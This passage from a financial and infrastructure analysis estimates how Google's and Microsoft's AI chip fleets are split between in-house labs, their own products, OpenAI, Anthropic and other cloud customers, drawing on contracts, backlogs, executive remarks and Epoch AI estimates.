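| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
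| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | after a serious breach, or for any capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | into 2029 | from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |

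Zinner explains why adding up these amounts would not show what Anthropic has to pay. The first three are minimums that Anthropic owes even if it leaves the chips idle. The SpaceX amount is a maximum, and either side can end the SpaceX agreements long before Anthropic has spent that much. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, but left this out of its table of commitments because the amount depends on what suppliers deliver.

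A backlog can be a poor guide to current use, as Anthropic's contract with Microsoft shows. Spread evenly over its term, the contract is worth about $6.7 billion a year, enough to rent nearly 600,000 H100e at $1.30 an hour. But Anthropic signed it in November 2025, and the period for its minimum spending began only a year later. An analyst who converted the contract into chips in early 2026 would have counted hundreds of thousands of H100e that Anthropic was not yet obliged to pay for.

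Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave, which runs through 2031 and averages about $2.3 billion a year, had a similar gap. In the first quarter of 2026, no customer except the two largest accounted for more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, so Meta paid at most $200 million. Epoch AI concludes that Meta was using no more than about a third of what the contract would eventually provide.

Anthropic's total obligations exceed its use by even more. By November 10 they had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Only $70.7 billion of that, or 8%, was due in the 12 months after September. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*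 (2026).

Future prices add another error, since AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued for seven years, a dollar would buy about six times as much computing in 2033 as in 2026. Backlog shares are also unreliable. Sean calculates that Anthropic's contract equals 19% of the backlog at Amazon's cloud business, but that backlog also includes ordinary cloud services and contracts of very different lengths. The filing is good evidence of which companies supply Anthropic and how much they can count on being paid, but not of how many of their chips Anthropic has today.

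### The delay between selling a chip and running it

Any estimate based on chip sales has to allow for the time between a chip's sale and its first use. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months after delivery, though it later cut this to weeks. The full delay can be longer because it also includes server assembly.

A given delay matters more the faster the fleet is growing. If a fleet grows by a factor of g each year and every chip takes L years to go into service, then:

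share of chips running = g^(−L)

The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. At that rate, if chips start running one quarter after they are sold, about 76% of the stock is running. If they take two quarters, about 58% is. Epoch AI's totals, derived from quarterly sales, imply similar shares. Of 20 million H100e sold, about 16 million would be running with a one-quarter delay and 12 million with a two-quarter delay. If the stock only doubled each year, a two-quarter delay would leave 71% running.

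Epoch AI argues that if installation delays kept growing, customers would eventually stop buying chips. Continued strong sales therefore suggest that installation had not fallen badly behind recently. Delays still occur, and Sean notes that Microsoft told investors in October 2026 that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

The choice of delay changes every share of the world total, so the table divides the central estimates for the end of 2025 by each of the three possible totals.

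| Developer | H100e | Share of 20 million sold | Share of 16 million running | Share of 12 million running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 9% | 11% | 15% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 6% | 7% | 10% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.6 million | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| Those three plus the labs at Google and Meta | 6.1 million | 31% | 38% | 51% |

The 51% is too high. OpenAI's and Anthropic's totals come mainly from their power capacity, so a longer delay barely changes them. The totals for Google's and Meta's labs come from chip purchases, so they fall when fewer of those chips are running. Epoch AI estimates that a two-quarter delay would leave about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's in service, compared with central estimates of 69% and 74%. At those lower shares, the five developers would have had about 5.7 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million.

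### Less than half of the world's AI computing

Epoch AI concluded in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the AI computing power running at the end of 2025. It added up rough shares, starting with an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30%. The chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add as much as 5 percentage points. Google and Meta owned about a third of the world's total, and if their labs used roughly half of that third, they would add about 15 points. That would bring the five developers' combined share to between 35% and 50%.

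Epoch AI published more detailed estimates for the same date in September 2026. The 6.1 million H100e in the table comes from these estimates, which are consistent with the earlier conclusion. The estimates for the labs at Google and Meta remain the most uncertain, because neither company says how much of its fleet its lab receives. If all five developers were at the top of their 90% intervals, they would have had nearly 9 million H100e, or about 55% of the 16 million running. All five estimates are unlikely to be that much too low, but a share slightly above half is possible.

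The five developers' share may have risen since then. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Its capacity could more than triple, because newer chips provide more computing for the same money. In May, Epoch AI expected the world's total AI computing power to about triple over the year.

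## Google: about half of its AI computing goes to the cloud business

The only published split at a hyperscaler comes from Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. At an investor conference on March 4, 2025, she said she expected "about half" of the company's AI computing that year to go to Google Cloud (Alphabet, 2025). On February 4, 2026, she forecast that the cloud business would get "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" that year (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026). At another conference a month later, she put the share at "approximately half or just over half" (Alphabet, 2026).

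All three statements are forecasts. When Ashkenazi made the first one, Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, but it spent $91.4 billion. Assuming the extra money bought AI computing in the same proportion as the rest, Google Cloud's share of the year's AI computing purchases could have been anywhere from 41%, if it got none of the extra computing, to 59%, if it got all of it. The true share was probably nearer the middle, because in February 2026 Ashkenazi referred back to her earlier comments without correcting them.

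### Half of what?

Ashkenazi has not said how Google measures the split. She gave the figures while explaining how Alphabet allocates its capital spending, so "half" could describe the chips Google buys in a year rather than its whole fleet. The difference is small for 2025, because Google added most of its fleet that year. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 4.98 million a year later. If Cloud had between 30% and 70% of the older chips and got half of the new ones, it would have ended 2025 with about 45% to 55% of the total.

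Whether the fleet is measured by cost or by computing power could matter more. Google's own teams mainly use TPUs, while Google Cloud offers its customers both TPUs and Nvidia chips, which cost more than TPUs for the same arithmetic speed. At the end of 2025, Nvidia chips made up about 1.23 million H100e of Google's fleet and TPUs made up 3.73 million. Suppose that all the Nvidia chips served Cloud and that TPUs cost 44% less per H100e. If Cloud had half of the fleet by cost, it would then have 40% by arithmetic speed. This is an extreme case, because some of Google's Nvidia chips probably do internal work.

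Cloud's share of capital spending would be different again, because much of that spending doesn't buy chips. Gerut (2026) reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet expects to spend $200 billion in 2026. Ashkenazi says servers account for only about 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, with data centers and networking equipment making up the rest. Half of the servers would therefore cost at most about $60 billion, or 30% of the total.

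### Four parts of the fleet

Even if Cloud has exactly half of Google's computing power, outside companies' own work gets less than half, because some of Cloud's share runs the Gemini services it sells to businesses. By early 2026 Google had sold more than 8 million seats of Gemini Enterprise. Customers who built Gemini and Google's other models into their own software were processing over 10 billion tokens, or pieces of text, per minute, up from 7 billion a quarter earlier.

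Epoch AI has built a model to estimate how much of the fleet supports Google DeepMind. It counts the lab's research and training, plus the chips that run DeepMind's models for anyone, including businesses and people who read the AI summaries in Google Search. The formula is:

DeepMind computing = running fleet × (Cloud share × DeepMind's part of the Cloud half + internal share × DeepMind's part of the internal half)

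The central values are a running fleet of 3.42 million H100e, with 50% going to Cloud, and DeepMind using 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half. DeepMind's share of the whole fleet is then 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 46%. The fleet therefore has four parts, which are DeepMind's share and the remainder in each half.

| Part of the fleet, end of 2025 | Calculation | Share | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
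| Gemini for businesses | 50% × 35% | 17.5% | 0.60 million |
| Outside customers and other cloud work | 50% × 65% | 32.5% | 1.11 million |
| DeepMind research and consumer Gemini | 50% × 57% | 28.5% | 0.97 million |
| Other internal uses, such as ads and recommendations | 50% × 43% | 21.5% | 0.74 million |

By these estimates, only about a third of Google's running chips do work for outsiders that doesn't involve Google's own models. These include chips Google rents out and chips that run other developers' models for cloud customers.

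Epoch AI's published estimate for DeepMind is 1.58 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.01 to 2.55 million. The interval for its share of the fleet is 32% to 67%. In an earlier analysis, from May 2026, Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind used slightly under half, reasoning that it would have more than half only if Gemini for businesses used more chips than Google's internal work outside DeepMind. In the table, Gemini for businesses has 17.5% and the other internal work has 21.5%, so DeepMind's share is 4 points below half.

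### Which inputs are guesses

Epoch AI estimates the running fleet from chip sales and an assumed installation delay, and the Cloud share from Ashkenazi's statements. It acknowledges that its figures for DeepMind's share of each half are largely guesses. The table below shows the effect of moving one input at a time to each end of its 90% interval while the others stay at their central values.

| Input | Central value | 90% interval | DeepMind share | DeepMind H100e |
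|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running fleet | 3.42 million | 2.62 to 4.55 million | 46% throughout | 1.2 to 2.1 million |
| Cloud share | 50% | 45% to 55% | 47% to 45% | 1.6 to 1.5 million |
| DeepMind's part of the Cloud half | 35% | 20% to 61% | 39% to 59% | 1.3 to 2.0 million |
| DeepMind's part of the internal half | 57% | 40% to 81% | 38% to 58% | 1.3 to 2.0 million |

The Cloud share is the only input Google has published, and it affects the estimate of DeepMind's share the least. Moving it from 45% to 55% changes DeepMind's share by only about 2 points, because DeepMind's models use a large part of both Cloud's computing and the rest. Each of the two guesses can change DeepMind's share by about 20 points. Epoch AI also assumes the two guesses tend to be wrong in the same direction, which widens the final range.

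Some evidence supports the guess about the Cloud half. Epoch AI reasons that Gemini for businesses probably used less than 1 million H100e, because Anthropic was ahead of Google in sales to businesses and probably used less than 1 million to run all its models. The Cloud half had between 1.6 and 2 million H100e, so Gemini's share of it was probably below 50%. Epoch AI bases Anthropic's lead over Google partly on a ranking by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which placed Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third. Epoch AI accepts that order but not necessarily the firm's market share figures.

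Epoch AI bases its estimate of the internal half mostly on Google's priorities. In 2023 Google's leaders saw ChatGPT and similar products as a threat to the survival of its search business, and the company has enough chips to give DeepMind as much computing power as OpenAI has. But Google also uses its chips for many other things, including advertising, translation, maps and self-driving cars.

Meta is a rough comparison, because its advertising business is about as large as Google's. Epoch AI's central estimates leave about 830,000 of Meta's running H100e for recommendation systems and other work outside its AI lab. If Google needed the same number for its own work outside DeepMind, DeepMind would get about 51% of the internal half, and its share of the whole fleet would fall from 46% to 43%. However, half of Meta's split is itself a guess, and Google may need more or fewer chips than Meta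 to choose an ad.

### The conflict with SemiAnalysis's estimate

SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind training takes roughly 40% of all Google's computing capacity. Epoch AI, which cites the figure, presumes that it includes research as well as full training runs. At 40% of the running fleet, DeepMind would have had about 1.37 million H100e for research and training at the end of 2025.

This is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's figure. Google Cloud's half doesn't include DeepMind's training, so the whole 40% would have to come from the internal half. That would leave 10% of the fleet, or about 340,000 H100e, for all of Google's other internal work, including the Gemini app (more than 750 million monthly users in early 2026), AI summaries in Search, advertising and YouTube. Meta appears to use more than twice as much outside its AI lab.

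The two figures may measure different things. If Google splits its computing by cost, the extreme case above would leave 60% of the arithmetic speed for internal use. DeepMind training could then take 40%, leaving 20%, or about 680,000 H100e, for Google's other internal work, which is tight but plausible. The estimates could also refer to different dates, or SemiAnalysis could have overestimated DeepMind's share. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Google hasn't said what unit it used.

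### What the expense line implies

As a separate check, Alphabet's accounts show that spending on "Alphabet-level activities", which include training Gemini, rose from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. These activities also include philanthropy and some legal and staff costs, so Epoch AI estimates that AI research was costing perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

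Only part of that money pays for computing. OpenAI spent about $8 billion of its $19 billion research and development budget on computing in 2025, or 42%. The same share at Google would be $6.3 billion to $8.4 billion a year. Google probably pays less than $1 per H100e-hour, because it uses mostly its own TPUs and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on Google's seventh-generation TPU costs 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200, which has a similar speed. At $1 per H100e-hour, $6.3 billion to $8.4 billion would pay for 720,000 to 960,000 H100e running all year, and at lower prices it would pay for more.

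Epoch AI similarly calculates that if half of the spending on Alphabet-level activities went to computing, DeepMind would have had more than 1 million H100e for research. It considers this perhaps too high and concludes that the accounts weakly support a figure of around 1 million.

That is slightly more than the 970,000 H100e in the four-part table, which also have to run Gemini for consumers. Either DeepMind's research used fewer chips than the accounts imply, or DeepMind had more than 57% of the internal half. The accounts therefore suggest a DeepMind share somewhat above 46%, while the comparison with Meta points to one slightly below it. A share above 60% looks unlikely if Cloud has half of the arithmetic speed, because it would leave less than 8% of the fleet for all of Google's other internal work.

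The expense line can't settle the conflict with SemiAnalysis. Running 1.37 million H100e for a year would cost $12 billion at $1 an hour each, or 60% to 80% of the estimated research spending. That seems too high, given what Google pays its researchers. But at 70 cents an hour, the cost would be $8.4 billion, which is plausible. The main argument against the 40% estimate is that it leaves too few chips for Google's other products.

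### Anthropic and the other outside customers

Anthropic is probably the largest outside user of Google's chips. By Epoch AI's central estimates, it had about 650,000 H100e in Nvidia chips and TPUs at the end of 2025, excluding its Trainium chips. If Google had supplied all of that, it would be nearly 60% of the 1.11 million H100e that Google devoted to outside customers and other cloud work. The real share must be lower, because Amazon supplied some of the Nvidia chips.

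Less is known about the rest. In the February 2026 call, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that Google Cloud's accelerators served "the leading frontier AI labs" and named Citadel Securities and Mercedes-Benz among its other customers. OpenAI signed a contract with Google in 2025. Meta reportedly agreed to pay Google $10 billion over six years. That is enough to rent roughly 140,000 H100e at the price Epoch AI assumes for Meta, but Meta was probably using little of that capacity by the end of 2025.

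Apple is harder to classify. It has chosen Google as its preferred cloud provider, and the two companies are working together on models based on Gemini technology. If Apple runs those models on Google's chips, Google Cloud will bill Apple as an outside customer, but an analyst could reasonably count the models as either Apple's or Google's.

Anthropic's use of Google's chips is set to grow sharply. In October 2025, Morgan Stanley expected Anthropic to spend $50 billion to $80 billion with Google Cloud over six years, according to *Morgan Stanley says Anthropic deal adds major tailwind to Google Cloud*. Anthropic signed an expansion of several gigawatts in April 2026.

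The $121.3 billion minimum that Anthropic now owes Google comes to about $16.6 billion a year if spread evenly through July 2033. That is enough to rent 1.6 million H100e at $1.15 an hour, the price implied by Anthropic's spending in late 2025, or 1.1 million at $1.70. Even 1.1 million equals the total used by Google's outside customers and other cloud work at the end of 2025. The contract won't provide that much at the start, since Epoch AI expects the new capacity to arrive over several years, and Morgan Stanley expected 2027 to be the first full year of revenue from the original deal.

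### How the contracts could change the split

Ashkenazi made her forecast of "just over half" for 2026 before Anthropic signed the April expansion. The contract could push Cloud's share above her forecast, but most of the effect should come in 2027 or later.

The effect depends on how fast the rest of Google's fleet grows. Suppose, for illustration, that Google has 10 million H100e running at the end of 2026, with 52% assigned to Cloud, and doubles the fleet in 2027. If it divided the new chips evenly between Cloud and internal use, Cloud's share would fall to 51%. If Anthropic instead rented 2 million of the new chips and Google divided the other 8 million evenly, Cloud would have 11.2 million of 20 million, or 56%. Google would still have 8.8 million for its own use, up from 4.8 million.

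Google can also supply Anthropic without adding to its own cloud fleet. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google sells TPU systems for customers to install in their own data centers, and names Anthropic as a buyer. If Anthropic bought the 2 million H100e in the example outright, Google would own 18 million, and Cloud would have 9.2 million of them, or 51%. Anthropic would have the same computing power, but Google's published split would hardly change.

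In August 2026 Morgan Stanley forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of the year, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. At the efficiency of Google's TPUs in 2025, about 1,009 H100e per megawatt, the 2027 sales would come to 3.2 million H100e, nearly as much as Google had running at the end of 2025. Newer TPUs would provide more H100e per megawatt. Google has not said whether its split includes chips that it sells this way.

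Outright sales also make revenue a worse guide to the split. Google Cloud's revenue rose from $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that doesn't necessarily mean Cloud was getting a larger share of the chips. The whole fleet was also growing quickly, and Google was preparing to rent more GPUs from SpaceX. Some of the new revenue may also have come from selling hardware. At the roughly $26 billion per gigawatt in Morgan Stanley's forecast, the 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems would bring in around $8 billion. If half of that came in the third quarter, it would account for $4 billion of the $13 billion increase, and the chips sold would no longer be in Google's fleet.

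## Microsoft: its own products, OpenAI and Azure customers

Microsoft does not publish how it divides its AI chips. Its executives have described an order of priority and given one hypothetical growth figure, and outsiders must infer the rest from contracts, revenue and chip estimates. Three groups compete for the chips. Microsoft uses them to develop models and to run Copilot, the AI assistant in products such as Word, Excel and the programming site GitHub. OpenAI rents a large block under long contracts. Other businesses use the remaining chips through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, either by renting them directly or by paying for access to models.

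Microsoft owned just under 3.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but some of them were not yet running. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reports that the company planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% in the fiscal year that began in July 2025. Newer chips provide more computing per megawatt, so its computing power probably grew faster than that. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, a delay of one to two quarters between buying and using a chip would leave 63% to 80% of the fleet running, or 2.2 to 2.8 million H100e. The estimates below assume that 2.5 million were running, plus about 300,000 rented from the neocloud CoreWeave, for a total of 2.8 million.

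### How much Azure growth Microsoft gave up

On January 28, 2026, an analyst asked Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, about capital spending that was growing faster than expected while Azure grew a little slower. Hood replied that if Microsoft had taken the GPUs that came online from July to December 2025 and "allocated them all to Azure, the KPI would have been over 40" (Microsoft, 2026). The KPI is Azure's yearly revenue growth, which was 39% in the last quarter of 2025.

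The difference in growth gives a rough count of the new chips that Microsoft kept for itself:

revenue forgone = (hypothetical growth − actual growth) × Azure revenue a year earlier

H100e = revenue forgone ÷ (price per H100e-hour × hours of use)

Microsoft did not disclose Azure's revenue for the last quarter of 2024, but Azure brought in more than $75 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. The quarter was the second of that fiscal year, and revenue grew each quarter, so Azure probably brought in about $18 billion. At that level, one percentage point of growth is worth about $180 million.

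The price is again an assumption. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, the price implied by Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, a chip that runs for the whole quarter earns about $3,750. Some of the chips in Hood's example arrived partway through the quarter. If all the chips in the example came online at an even pace from July to December, they were available for an average of 75% of the quarter and would have earned an average of about $2,800 each. Dividing $180 million by $2,800 gives about 64,000 H100e.

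This is a minimum because "over 40" has no upper limit. The table shows how quickly the count rises if Hood had a higher growth rate in mind. The last column assumes that Microsoft's running fleet grew 2.5-fold a year to reach 2.5 million H100e, and so added about 920,000 in the six months.

| Azure growth if it had received all the new GPUs | Revenue forgone in the quarter | H100e kept for Microsoft's own use | Share of the new H100e |
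|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0.18 billion | 64,000 | 7% |
| 42% | $0.54 billion | 192,000 | 21% |
| 45% | $1.08 billion | 384,000 | 42% |
| 50% | $1.98 billion | 703,000 | 76% |

The minimum itself depends on the assumed rental price, falling from 84,000 H100e at $1.30 an hour to 54,000 at $2.00. Azure might also have earned more than the rental price by selling access to models, in which case fewer chips would account for the same revenue. Growth reported as 39% could have been almost 39.5% before rounding, which would cut the count nearly in half. At constant exchange rates, growth was 38%, which would double the count.

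The lower rows of the table are more plausible as an upper limit than as an estimate. Hood was defending Azure's growth to disappointed investors and had good reason to give a high number, so she would probably not have said "over 40" if she believed Azure could have grown by 50%. Growth of 40% to 45% fits her wording better and would mean that Microsoft kept between 7% and 42% of its new computing power.

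Hood's "Azure" includes the chips that OpenAI rents. Her statement therefore helps separate Microsoft's own use from that of all its cloud customers, but it can't show how much OpenAI had.

### Copilot before Azure customers

On Microsoft's October 2025 call, Hood said that Azure probably bore most of the revenue impact of the shortage, because Microsoft first supplied Copilot, its security products, GitHub, and its own researchers and product engineers. In January 2026 she said more explicitly that Copilot came first, then research and development, and that Azure received the remainder. She suggested that investors treat her forecasts of Azure's growth as forecasts of how much capacity Microsoft would allocate to it.

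Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave the commercial reason on the same January call, saying that a new Copilot subscriber may be worth as much to Microsoft over time as a new Azure customer. He said the company therefore wants to build the most valuable mix of businesses rather than maximize one of them.

In July 2026, Microsoft executives told Business Insider that the company was so short of computing power that it served Copilot before Azure customers, according to *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026). Microsoft had meanwhile raised its cloud sales quotas by 30%, even though cloud customers were the last to get new chips.

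The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft expected. Hood at first forecast that it would ease during the fiscal year ending in June 2026. In October 2025 she said it would last at least until the end of that fiscal year, and on the April 2026 call she extended this to at least the end of 2026. On the July call she described "a relatively extreme moment" in which demand exceeded supply (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that she said in October that demand was still higher than supply.

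Azure's growth sped up even though it was last in line for chips, rising from 39% at the end of 2025 to 40%, 43% and then 48% in the next three quarters. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Azure earned $33.17 billion in the September 2026 quarter, the first quarterly figure Microsoft has disclosed for it. A small part of each delivery can still be many chips when the deliveries are large, and Microsoft added about a gigawatt of total data center capacity in the June quarter alone. Microsoft also got more work out of the chips it had. Hood said that efficiency gains had freed capacity, which Azure quickly sold, and Nadella said that Microsoft had nearly halved the time between receiving new GPUs in its largest regions and running them.

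The priority affects some Azure customers more than others. In January Hood said that Microsoft's largest customers had contracts for GPUs covering the chips' entire useful life. Microsoft has committed those chips and can't take them back for Copilot. The shortage falls mainly on customers without such contracts and on those waiting for new capacity.

Microsoft's categories also differ from Google's. Google includes the Gemini subscriptions it sells to businesses in its cloud half, while Hood counts Microsoft 365 Copilot, a similar product, as Microsoft's own use. Under Hood's method, Google's cloud share would exclude those subscriptions and could be as low as about a third. GitHub Copilot further complicates the comparison because Hood lists it among Microsoft's own products, but its usage fees contributed to Azure's reported growth in the June 2026 quarter.

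### OpenAI's contract

Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud supplier. While that arrangement lasted, almost any increase in OpenAI's computing needs added to the demand for chips that Microsoft owned or rented.

In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive cloud arrangement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business first but could go elsewhere if Microsoft declined. OpenAI then signed large contracts with Oracle and CoreWeave. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal in October 2025, when the companies signed a broader agreement. OpenAI also committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*. Microsoft's backlog supports that figure, since it rose from nearly $400 billion at the end of September to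 $625 billion at the end of December.

Nadella has presented the loosening as a choice. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reports that in October 2025 he said Microsoft would turn down business that was too concentrated and that it had to fund its own research and models. A year later he said more bluntly that selling large amounts of capacity to "like four customers" might produce a few quarters of growth, but that he did not consider it a business. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he added that Microsoft would still accept large contracts at the right price.

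Since the April 2026 renegotiation, businesses can buy OpenAI's models from other clouds, which could move some of the work off Microsoft's chips. But Microsoft now keeps all the revenue from hosting the models, so each chip it assigns to that work earns more. It is unclear whether Microsoft will use more or fewer chips to host the models overall. While Azure is short of chips, Microsoft can easily find other uses for any that become free.

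OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's backlog in January 2026, or $281 billion. That figure greatly overstates OpenAI's share of the chips in use. Microsoft expected to earn about a quarter of its total backlog within 12 months. On that schedule, OpenAI would have paid Microsoft about $70 billion in a year. But OpenAI planned to spend only about $50 billion on computing with all its suppliers in 2026, so most of the contract must cover later years.

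OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog has probably fallen since January. The backlog grew from $627 billion to $678 billion between March and June, and Hood attributed all of the increase to customers other than frontier model companies. If OpenAI still accounted for $281 billion, its share in June was 41%. The backlog was $677 billion at the end of September, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results.

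Revenue is better evidence of current use. Hood said in July that nearly 90% of the $214 billion in cloud revenue for the fiscal year came from customers other than frontier model companies. Frontier model companies therefore paid a little over 10%, or at least $21 billion. The fiscal year ran from July 2025 to June 2026, so its midpoint was the end of December, the date of Epoch AI's chip estimates. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, $21 billion a year would rent about 1.4 million H100e.

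OpenAI probably accounted for most of that, but other developers also use Azure, and some of the money paid for storage and ordinary computing. The total may also include the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft. All three would reduce the number of chips. A lower rental price, or a frontier share closer to 12%, would raise it.

Subtracting the capacity that OpenAI's other suppliers provided gives a lower figure. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e, of which it rented roughly 110,000 directly from CoreWeave. Oracle owned just over 1 million. If three-quarters of those were running, and all the running ones served OpenAI, Oracle would have supplied about 750,000 and Microsoft some 900,000. Microsoft's number was probably higher, because Oracle also had other customers. The two methods suggest that OpenAI used between 0.9 and 1.5 million of Microsoft's H100e.

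### Why Microsoft rents from CoreWeave

Microsoft is the second-largest owner of AI chips, but it also rents them, which gave it capacity sooner than it could build its own. CoreWeave could offer chips already installed in data centers with power. Hood said in October 2025 that for several years Microsoft had been short of space and electricity more than GPUs. She has described its largest sites, in Wisconsin and Atlanta, as taking several years to deliver.

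Microsoft is CoreWeave's largest customer and accounted for 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or about $900 million. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that would rent 245,000 H100e for the quarter. If Microsoft instead had 45% of the roughly 781,000 H100e that CoreWeave was running at the end of 2025, it would have 351,000. This report uses an estimate of 300,000, which is near the middle of that range.

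The rented chips add more than a tenth to the computing power that Microsoft can allocate, but outsiders don't know who uses them. Some may have served OpenAI, and some may have run Copilot or replaced Microsoft's own chips that it had assigned to other work. Because Microsoft can run many kinds of work on the same hardware, even a precise count would not show which group benefited.

Renting also makes Azure depend on other companies' construction schedules. Capital spending was $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter, and Hood said late deliveries of rented capacity had held it down. She did not name the suppliers. Azure's revenue still beat analysts' forecast of $32.32 billion, so the delays can't have cancelled out the other capacity Microsoft added.

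### Chips for Microsoft's own models

Microsoft used OpenAI's models for most of its early Copilot products, but it also trains its own under the name MAI. In August 2025 it released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, reportedly on about 15,000 H100s. Meta had used 16,000 for Llama 3 405B a year earlier. Microsoft had the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s available at the end of 2025, and 15,000 is about 0.5% of that. Renting 15,000 H100s for a year at $1.70 an hour each would cost about $220 million.

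Microsoft has since released many more models without saying how many chips it used to train them. In July 2026 Nadella counted more than a dozen new ones, including MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model, and specialized models for programming, security, speech and images. The figure of 15,000 H100s is therefore out of date as a measure of Microsoft's research computing. In January, Hood said Microsoft was increasing the share of capacity going to research teams, and in July she again named computing for research among the main reasons for higher operating expenses.

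Microsoft's $17.4 billion contract with Nebius, which supplies its internal AI team, suggests a much larger scale. If the payments were spread evenly over five years, Microsoft could rent about 230,000 H100e at $1.70 an hour, more than 15 times the size of the MAI-1-preview cluster. Nebius had to build the capacity first, so the team probably had far fewer of these chips at the end of 2025.

The newer models also affect how many chips Copilot needs. Nadella said that Microsoft's own speech model had cut GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, the company's business software, and that its image model had cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. If costs are proportional to the number of chips, a feature that needed 10,000 H100e would need 1,600 after an 84% cut. Microsoft could give the other 8,400 to researchers or Azure customers, but it could also use them for more Copilot features, so a more efficient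 model does not necessarily reduce Copilot's share.

Microsoft has begun adding its own accelerator, Maia 200, to its fleet. Nadella said it performs more than 10,000 trillion operations per second in a 4-bit format. If its 8-bit speed is half that, each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. Microsoft planned to use the first chips for its superintelligence team, which builds its most advanced models, and to run models for Copilot and for Foundry, Azure's service for selling access to models. By July 2026 the chips were running OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own. Microsoft has not said how many it has installed.

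### A range for each group

The evidence supports a rough range for OpenAI's use and a less well-supported one for Microsoft's own use. The Microsoft range, 7% to 42%, assumes that the company kept the same share of its whole fleet for itself as it did of the new chips in Hood's example.

| Group | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of 2.8 million | How the range is derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.9 to 1.5 million | 32% to 54% | Revenue from frontier companies, and OpenAI's total minus its other suppliers |
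| Copilot and Microsoft's other own use | 0.2 to 1.2 million | 7% to 42% | Hood's statement, with Azure growth of 40% to 45% |
| Other Azure customers | no useful range | no useful range | What the first two groups leave |

Microsoft's own use was more likely in the lower half of the range. Epoch AI's high estimate for all the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts is about 435,000 H100e, some of which Azure customers used. To reach 1.2 million, Microsoft would have needed at least another 765,000 for research, for running its own models, and for products such as Bing and LinkedIn. That is possible, but it is a very large amount for a company whose best-documented training run used 15,000 H100s.

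That leaves between 0.1 and 1.7 million H100e for other Azure customers, and uncertainty about the fleet's size would widen that range. Microsoft's reported revenue suggests that the top of the range is too high. At $1.70 an hour, 1.7 million H100e would earn $25 billion a year, and the 900,000 that OpenAI would have in that case would earn another $13 billion. The $38 billion total exceeds the $37 billion annual rate that Microsoft reported for its entire AI business in April 2026, which also included Copilot. This check assumes that Microsoft counts OpenAI's payments as AI revenue, which it has not confirmed.

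If OpenAI had 1.2 million H100e and Microsoft used 0.6 million itself, other customers would have had 1 million, or 36%. This is only an illustration, since a change of 300,000 in either OpenAI's or Microsoft's figure would change the result by nearly a third. The mix of other customers is also changing. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft, large enough to rent several hundred thousand H100e, took effect in November 2026, and Microsoft will not be able to move those chips to Copilot when capacity is short.

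## Amazon and Oracle: fleets filled largely by outside AI developers

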